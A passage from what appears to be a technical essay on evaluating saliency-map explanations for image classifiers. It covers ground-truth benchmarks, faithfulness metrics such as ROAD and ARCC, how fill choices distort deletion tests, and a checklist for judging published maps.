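The metrics above compare a map with the model's responses to additional perturbations. A more direct test is to build a model or a set of images for which the important pixels are known. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) reviews several such approaches. Some researchers replace the trained network with explicit rules, some compute the label from a property such as the area of a region, and some generate images of birds whose class depends on parts such as the beak and wings.

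In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tested the metrics themselves on images where the correct answer was known. They placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same range of backgrounds, so the background could not help a network identify the shape. Networks trained on these images reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers then measured how well each metric's scores agreed with the maps' similarity to the true shape.

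Average Drop, a widely used metric, did worst. It multiplies the image by the map and measures how far the class probability falls, so a map that marks every pixel as important gets a perfect score. In a separate test on ImageNet, a map with a value of 0.5 almost everywhere also did well, probably because networks can still recognise an image at half brightness, as Sakowicz's dimming experiment showed. ROAD was more reliable. It removes pixels from most to least important and in the reverse order, fills them with a noisy blend of their surroundings, and compares the resulting scores. But it uses only the map's ranking of the pixels, not their values.

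Domeniconi and colleagues propose a metric, ARCC, which combines ROAD with a penalty for large highlighted areas and a check that the map stays similar when recomputed on the masked image. ARCC agreed best with the true shapes, but those shapes are often small, so the size penalty was likely to help. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of synthetic birds where the reference score comes from removing body parts, ARCC and ROAD were about equal.

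Even here, it is not certain which pixels a correct map should highlight. A network may tell a triangle from a square by its corners alone, and a map that correctly showed only the corners would lose points. The pixels inside an empty circle belong to the background, but they are also evidence because they distinguish it from a filled circle.

Other tests get a known answer in different ways. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) uses models whose output is a sum of separate effects, so the right contributions follow from the formula. *F-Fidelity* (2024) adds increasing amounts of noise to an explanation method and checks whether a metric ranks the resulting versions in the right order. That order is right only if the original maps were good, because noise can't do much harm to a map that was already wrong. *Attribution Through the Decoder*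 (2026) measures how much importance falls on the relevant region in synthetic tasks, but has to use a deletion test for real tasks. Its plant photographs have a black background, so black is a more natural fill than usual.

Fel and colleagues did not test EVA against known answers, but a test could reveal the error from bounding each class separately. The tester multiplies the brightness of one corner of the image by a constant and adds the result to every class's logit. This leaves the probabilities and margins unchanged for every image, so a map of the decision should not change. If EVA bounds each class on its own, the corner's importance will rise as the constant grows, as it did for $x_2$ in the two-pixel network.

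### How the fill can hide the differences

The correct saliency map is rarely known for a deployed model, so the choice of what replaces removed pixels in the usual metrics still matters. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested six class-specific saliency methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They ran the deletion test with four ways of removing parts of the image and included a random ranking for comparison.

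| Removal | Random ranking | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the image | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

When Poolpol and colleagues filled the removed patches with black, set far below any value in the test scans, a random ranking of patches did about as well as the real methods. Patches that extreme probably confuse the network wherever they are. Attention masking, which makes the transformer ignore the removed patches, separated the methods most clearly from chance. Poolpol and colleagues write that fixed fills in general made the methods perform like random masking, but their white fill did separate the methods from random masking. Which of the two best methods came first also depended on the fill. The study covers 116 test scans and a model with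 57% accuracy, so the ranking of the methods may not carry over to other models.

The fill also makes published scores hard to compare. For VGG16 on ImageNet, Petsiuk and colleagues report insertion scores of 0.666 for RISE and 0.615 for Grad-CAM, while Fel and colleagues report 0.276 and 0.232. Petsiuk and colleagues started from a blurred image, partly because it gave every method a higher score. Fel and colleagues started from random noise. The scores differ about eight times as much between the papers as between the methods.

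Akter and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, add that the regions and the order of removal can change the outcome. They treat deletion and insertion as complementary evidence, not as definitive measures of a map's quality. This seems right, provided that a random ranking scores clearly worse under the same settings.

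### Checks for a published map

A reader who has to rely on a published map can reasonably ask for the following:

- The settings that define the map. For a sampled map, these are the cells, the fill, the mask distribution and N. For EVA, they are ε, the grid, the kind of bounds and, in the hybrid, the layer where sampling stops.
- The correlation between two maps of this particular image from independent masks. An average over a dataset is not enough.
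- The same map with a different fill and a shifted grid.
- The scores of a random ranking and of a map that ignores the model, such as a blob in the centre, on the same metric with the same fill.
- The map after someone has randomised the network's weights. If it looks much the same, it isn't explaining what the network learned. Poolpol and colleagues cite earlier work showing that some saliency methods fail this test.
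- A result on at least one metric that doesn't share the method's formula, baseline value or attack, with the spread between images.
- For any guarantee, the exact quantity and network that it covers. A bound on the margin doesn't guarantee a cell's score.
- A test with a planted answer, using the same code and settings.

One test is to train a copy of the network on images in which a small cross always accompanies one class, confirm that the copy relies on the cross, and check whether the saliency map highlights it. Success on the copy doesn't prove that the map of the original network is right. But if the method fails to highlight a cross that determines the predicted class, there is little reason to trust it on subtler evidence.
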